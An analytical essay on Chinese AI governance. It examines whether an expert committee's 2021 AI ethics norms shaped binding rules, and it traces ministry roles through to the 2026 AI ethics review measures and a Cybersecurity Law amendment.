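In 2023 Sheehan wrote that MOST had "taken a back seat" on the targeted regulations. He thought its profile might rise as regulators turned to how companies train AI models, since research and development is its main field. The ministry's signature on the Generative AI Measures, dated the same day as his paper, fits this prediction. But Singer and Sheehan call MOST important but "clearly secondary" in the period of the first two rules. For the period after ChatGPT, they name the CAC and the planning agency as the key bodies and don't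 describe MOST regaining influence. They mention that MOST set up advisory committees after 2017 but give none of them a role in the three rules.

In 2021, before the CAC had released any of the three drafts, MERICS wrote that academics seemed to be gaining influence over official AI governance, and gave Xue and Zeng's membership of the committee as an example. It left open how far academics could affect regulation directly. Scholars have since clearly influenced the rules, through the sociological research behind the worker clause and through criticism of the generative AI draft. But none of the scholars known to have had this influence is a known member of the committee.

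Chen and Xu's 2025 article *State, society, and market* goes further, arguing that the state, companies and society produce China's AI rules together. Its evidence comes from the protection of minors and online content regulation. This supports Sheehan's view that the rules aren't simply orders from the top, but it offers little evidence about the influence of the committee, which was only one of many groups offering ideas.

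Shen and Liu give the account most favourable to the committee. They describe a development from "soft law", meaning guidelines and voluntary standards, to binding "hard law", and say that the 2019 Principles "establish the basic ethical framework for responsible AI in China". But they mainly describe a sequence, in which guidelines filled the gap until legislation was in place, and they don't trace any clause of the binding rules to the committee.

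Shen and Liu assess the draft Recommendation Rules against transparency, fairness, controllability and accountability, which they present as generally accepted principles of algorithm governance. They identify one way soft law can gain binding force, which is for a law to refer to a technical standard. None of the three rules refers to the committee's texts.

Xue himself makes a more modest claim. In an interview on a Tsinghua University website, he said the committee launched the 2021 Norms at the Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology conference in Beijing, because he expected it to bring them the most attention. He said the committee's work gave companies a clear standard and government departments "an effective guideline" (有效的准则). He didn't name a department that had used either text.

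## Did the committee's ethics norms become binding by another route?

Some of the norms' wording probably became binding, but the duty to carry out ethics review goes back to a draft that MOST published in July 2021, two months before the committee issued the 2021 Norms. The latest rules on ethics review, which MIIT and nine other bodies published in April 2026, state two of their principles in exactly the same words as the Norms. However, neither the rules nor MIIT's explanation of them mentions the committee, and most of the review procedure comes from MOST's earlier documents.

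### From MOST's draft to the 2026 Measures

MOST's draft became party and government policy in March 2022 (the 2022 Opinions). The final version, translated in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), sets five principles for all scientific research: advance human well-being, respect the right to life, uphold fairness and justice, control risks reasonably, and stay open and transparent. It also keeps the draft's requirement that institutions working on AI have review committees. CSET says the final version closely resembles the July 2021 draft, so the Norms came too late to shape its basic design.

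Committee members could still have advised MOST before July 2021. Xiangli Bin, a vice-minister of science and technology, said that experts in science, ethics and law had developed the five principles and that these drew on international consensus, according to the website of the State Council of China. That description fits Xue and Zeng, but also many other people. The 2022 Opinions put a different body, the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, in charge of guiding the new system, and called for turning important ethics norms into laws and regulations. The committee's Norms were an obvious candidate, but the Opinions don't name them.

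MOST and nine other bodies, not including the CAC, then issued general rules on ethics review, in force from 1 December 2023 (the 2023 Measures). CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) translates them in full. The Measures set out who sits on a review committee, how it reaches decisions and which research needs a second review.

In August 2025 MIIT published a draft specifically about AI. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) lists eleven bodies as the draft's authors, including the CAC under its party name. The final version (the 2026 Measures) is dated 20 March 2026, though MIIT didn't publish it until early April. It has ten signatories, because the education ministry joined and the culture ministry and the financial regulator dropped out.

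The CAC is still among the ten signatories, but it moved from second place to eighth and signed under its state name, as a list of new regulations by the law firm Han Kun confirms. The lower position probably doesn't mean a smaller role, because the party office comes before most ministries in other joint documents on the same list.

### How a review works

The 2026 Measures cover AI research and development in mainland China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The official Chinese text makes universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for reviewing their own projects. Organizations whose work is ethically sensitive must set up an AI ethics committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

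The 2023 Measures apply to anything the new text doesn't cover, and they require an ethics review committee to have at least seven members, some from outside the organisation. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), a summary for European standards bodies, mistakenly gives the minimum as five, which is the quorum for a meeting.

An organisation without a capable committee must hire an outside service centre. Local authorities and ministries may set up these centres. A centre can't carry out both the first and second reviews of the same project.

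The project's leader submits a plan covering the algorithms, data sources, tests and intended users, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The reviewers normally have 30 days to approve the project, reject it, or ask for changes before reviewing it again. An applicant can appeal within three working days, but the appeal goes back to the same reviewers. Two reviewers can handle a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. After approval, the reviewers generally check the project at least once a year and can suspend or end it.

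Three kinds of development need a second review by outside experts:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

All three were already on the 2023 list, alongside four kinds of biomedical research. The Norms contain no such list.

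Suppose a private company is developing a recommendation system for a popular short-video app. The system could spread political messages quickly, so it creates a risk to public order and falls into the second category. The company's ethics committee would first examine issues such as bias in the training data and whether users can control the system. If the committee approved the project, the company would apply to the provincial authority for a second review. The outside panel would have 30 days to respond, and the company's committee would have to base its final decision on the panel's opinion. Follow-up reviews would take place at least every six months.

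The company might be able to skip the second review. Under Article 26, a project may not need one if it is already subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, provided that ethics is part of that oversight. The exemption seems to fit this company because the Recommendation Rules already require it to have an ethics review system. It must also file its algorithm and undergo a security assessment, according to Han Kun's overview of Chinese AI regulation. But ethics review begins during development, and the company files only after launch. Article 26 doesn't specify whether a company can rely on a filing it hasn't made yet.

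Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes a stronger link, saying that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. No article in the official text requires this. The claim could reflect how the CAC handles filings in practice, but the 2026 Measures connect the two systems only through the exemption.

### What follows a breach

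The 2026 Measures contain no penalties of their own. Article 32 instead refers violations to existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. The 2025 draft named only the last of these.

The 2023 Measures give examples of violations, including forging review documents, starting work without approval and skipping a required second review. Sanctions in the 2022 Opinions include stopping the project, recovering its funding and temporarily barring the people responsible from government-funded research. Losing public money would hurt a university laboratory much more than a large platform that pays for its own research.

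The 2026 Measures probably contain no penalties because of their legal status. The ten bodies issued them through a notice, not by signed order like the Generative AI Measures, which suggests that they rank below departmental rules and so can't create penalties. Organisations are still expected to comply, but the 2026 Measures are a weaker kind of binding text than the three rules.

### How closely do the criteria match the Norms?

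Article 15 of the 2026 Measures lists six areas for reviewers to examine. Five of them correspond to basic requirements in the Norms, though the details often differ.

| Basic requirement in the 2021 Norms | What reviewers examine in 2026 | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance human welfare | Scientific and social value, contribution to human welfare, balance of risks and benefits | Same theme, but the criteria closely follow the 2023 Measures |
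| Promote fairness and justice | Selection of training data, system design, safeguards against bias and "algorithmic exploitation" | Similar aim, without the Norms' call to offer vulnerable groups alternatives to AI |
| Protect privacy and security | Protection of private data during collection, storage, processing and use | Same theme, but the list of data activities comes from the 2023 Measures |
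| Ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy | Robustness, users' ability to control and intervene in the system, monitoring and emergency plans | Close on human control, but with no right to refuse an AI service |
| Strengthen responsibility | Logs that make data, algorithms and models traceable, staff qualifications | Partial, because the Norms focus on humans' ultimate responsibility |
| Improve ethical literacy | Nothing | Article 7 promotes public education separately |

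The remaining area is transparency and explainability. The Norms include it among their specific requirements for researchers, but not among the six basic ones.

The 2026 Measures come closer than any of the three rules to the Norms' right to halt an AI system. Reviewers must now consider whether users can "control, guide and intervene in" a system's basic operations, but this gives users no right that they could enforce themselves.

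The general clauses provide better evidence of borrowing. Article 3 lists seven principles, and the first five repeat the 2023 Measures word for word. The other two, 保护隐私安全 ("protect privacy and security") and 确保可控可信 ("ensure controllability and trustworthiness"), have the same wording as the third and fourth basic requirements in the committee's text. The opening articles of this document and the committee's text also share the phrase 促进公平、公正、和谐、安全 ("promote fairness, justice, harmony and safety"). The equivalent article in the 2023 Measures mentions only "responsible innovation".

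These similarities are probably not all coincidence. The drafters may have used the Norms directly or taken the phrases from another document published in the intervening four years. The committee would still have had indirect influence if that document had borrowed the phrases from it. But the drafters don't seem to have worked systematically from the committee's list. The 2025 draft included controllability and accountability among its principles but left out privacy. The final version added privacy and dropped accountability.

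MIIT also had a source of its own for the review criteria. In a July 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI, published before the Norms, its think tank CAICT called for reliability and controllability, transparency and explainability, data protection, clear responsibility, and diversity and inclusion. These principles largely overlap with Article 15.

The legal-basis clause does not support the idea that the Norms became binding. In both the 2025 draft and the final version, Article 1 cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, the 2022 Opinions and the 2023 Measures, followed by a general reference to other laws and provisions. It does not name the committee's texts. This omission matters more here than in the Recommendation Rules, which cite only laws and regulations, because here the drafters also cited a policy document and an earlier set of trial measures. They may still have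 considered an advisory committee's work too low in rank to include.

MIIT's official explanation also traces the 2026 Measures to the 2022 Opinions, the 2023 Measures and a July 2024 meeting of the Central Committee that again called for stronger ethics governance. Wei Yiming, an industry and information technology expert quoted in Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026), calls the 2026 Measures an extension of the existing framework for science ethics. The expert committee had invited government departments to write more detailed rules based on its Norms, but nothing in these accounts suggests that MIIT was responding to that invitation.

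### Why does MIIT lead?

The formal basis for MIIT's role is the 2023 Measures, which put MOST in charge of guiding ethics oversight overall but let the ministry responsible for each industry supervise reviews and write detailed rules for its own field. The 2026 Measures apply this division to AI. MOST still coordinates science ethics nationally, while MIIT leads on AI ethics and interprets the new text. The two ministries jointly decide the list of AI projects that need a second review, which MOST previously published itself.

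This explains why MIIT could take the lead, but not why it did in 2025. One likely factor is the March 2023 government reorganisation, which transferred MOST's responsibility for high-tech industrial policy to MIIT. The 2026 Measures also have an industrial purpose. They include a chapter on services and promotion, and MIIT emphasises lower compliance costs for companies in its explanation of them.

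MIIT is now also responsible for putting the system into practice. In May 2026 it announced a pilot programme in provincial-level regions that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). This means that MOST, the ministry the committee has ties to, no longer leads on AI ethics rules. But MOST did sign the 2026 Measures, so the committee could still have passed on suggestions through it.

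### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

In October 2025, the legislature also added AI ethics to the Cybersecurity Law through an amendment in force from 1 January 2026. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure, "improving AI ethics norms" (完善人工智能伦理规范), and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no detailed duties for companies, so a company wouldn't violate it merely by skipping an ethics review.

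MIIT published its draft of the 2026 Measures two months before the Cybersecurity Law amendment passed, and the final text cites that law only as a basis for penalties. SESEC nevertheless presents the amendment as calling for the more concrete mechanism that the Measures later supplied.

The committee probably had little influence on Article 20. The article uses the same Chinese term for "ethics norms" as the title of the 2021 Norms, but the State Council's 2017 AI plan had made such norms a national goal before the committee existed. The word "improving" implies that some norms already exist, and the committee's are among them. But Article 20 doesn't name the 2021 Norms or give them legal force.
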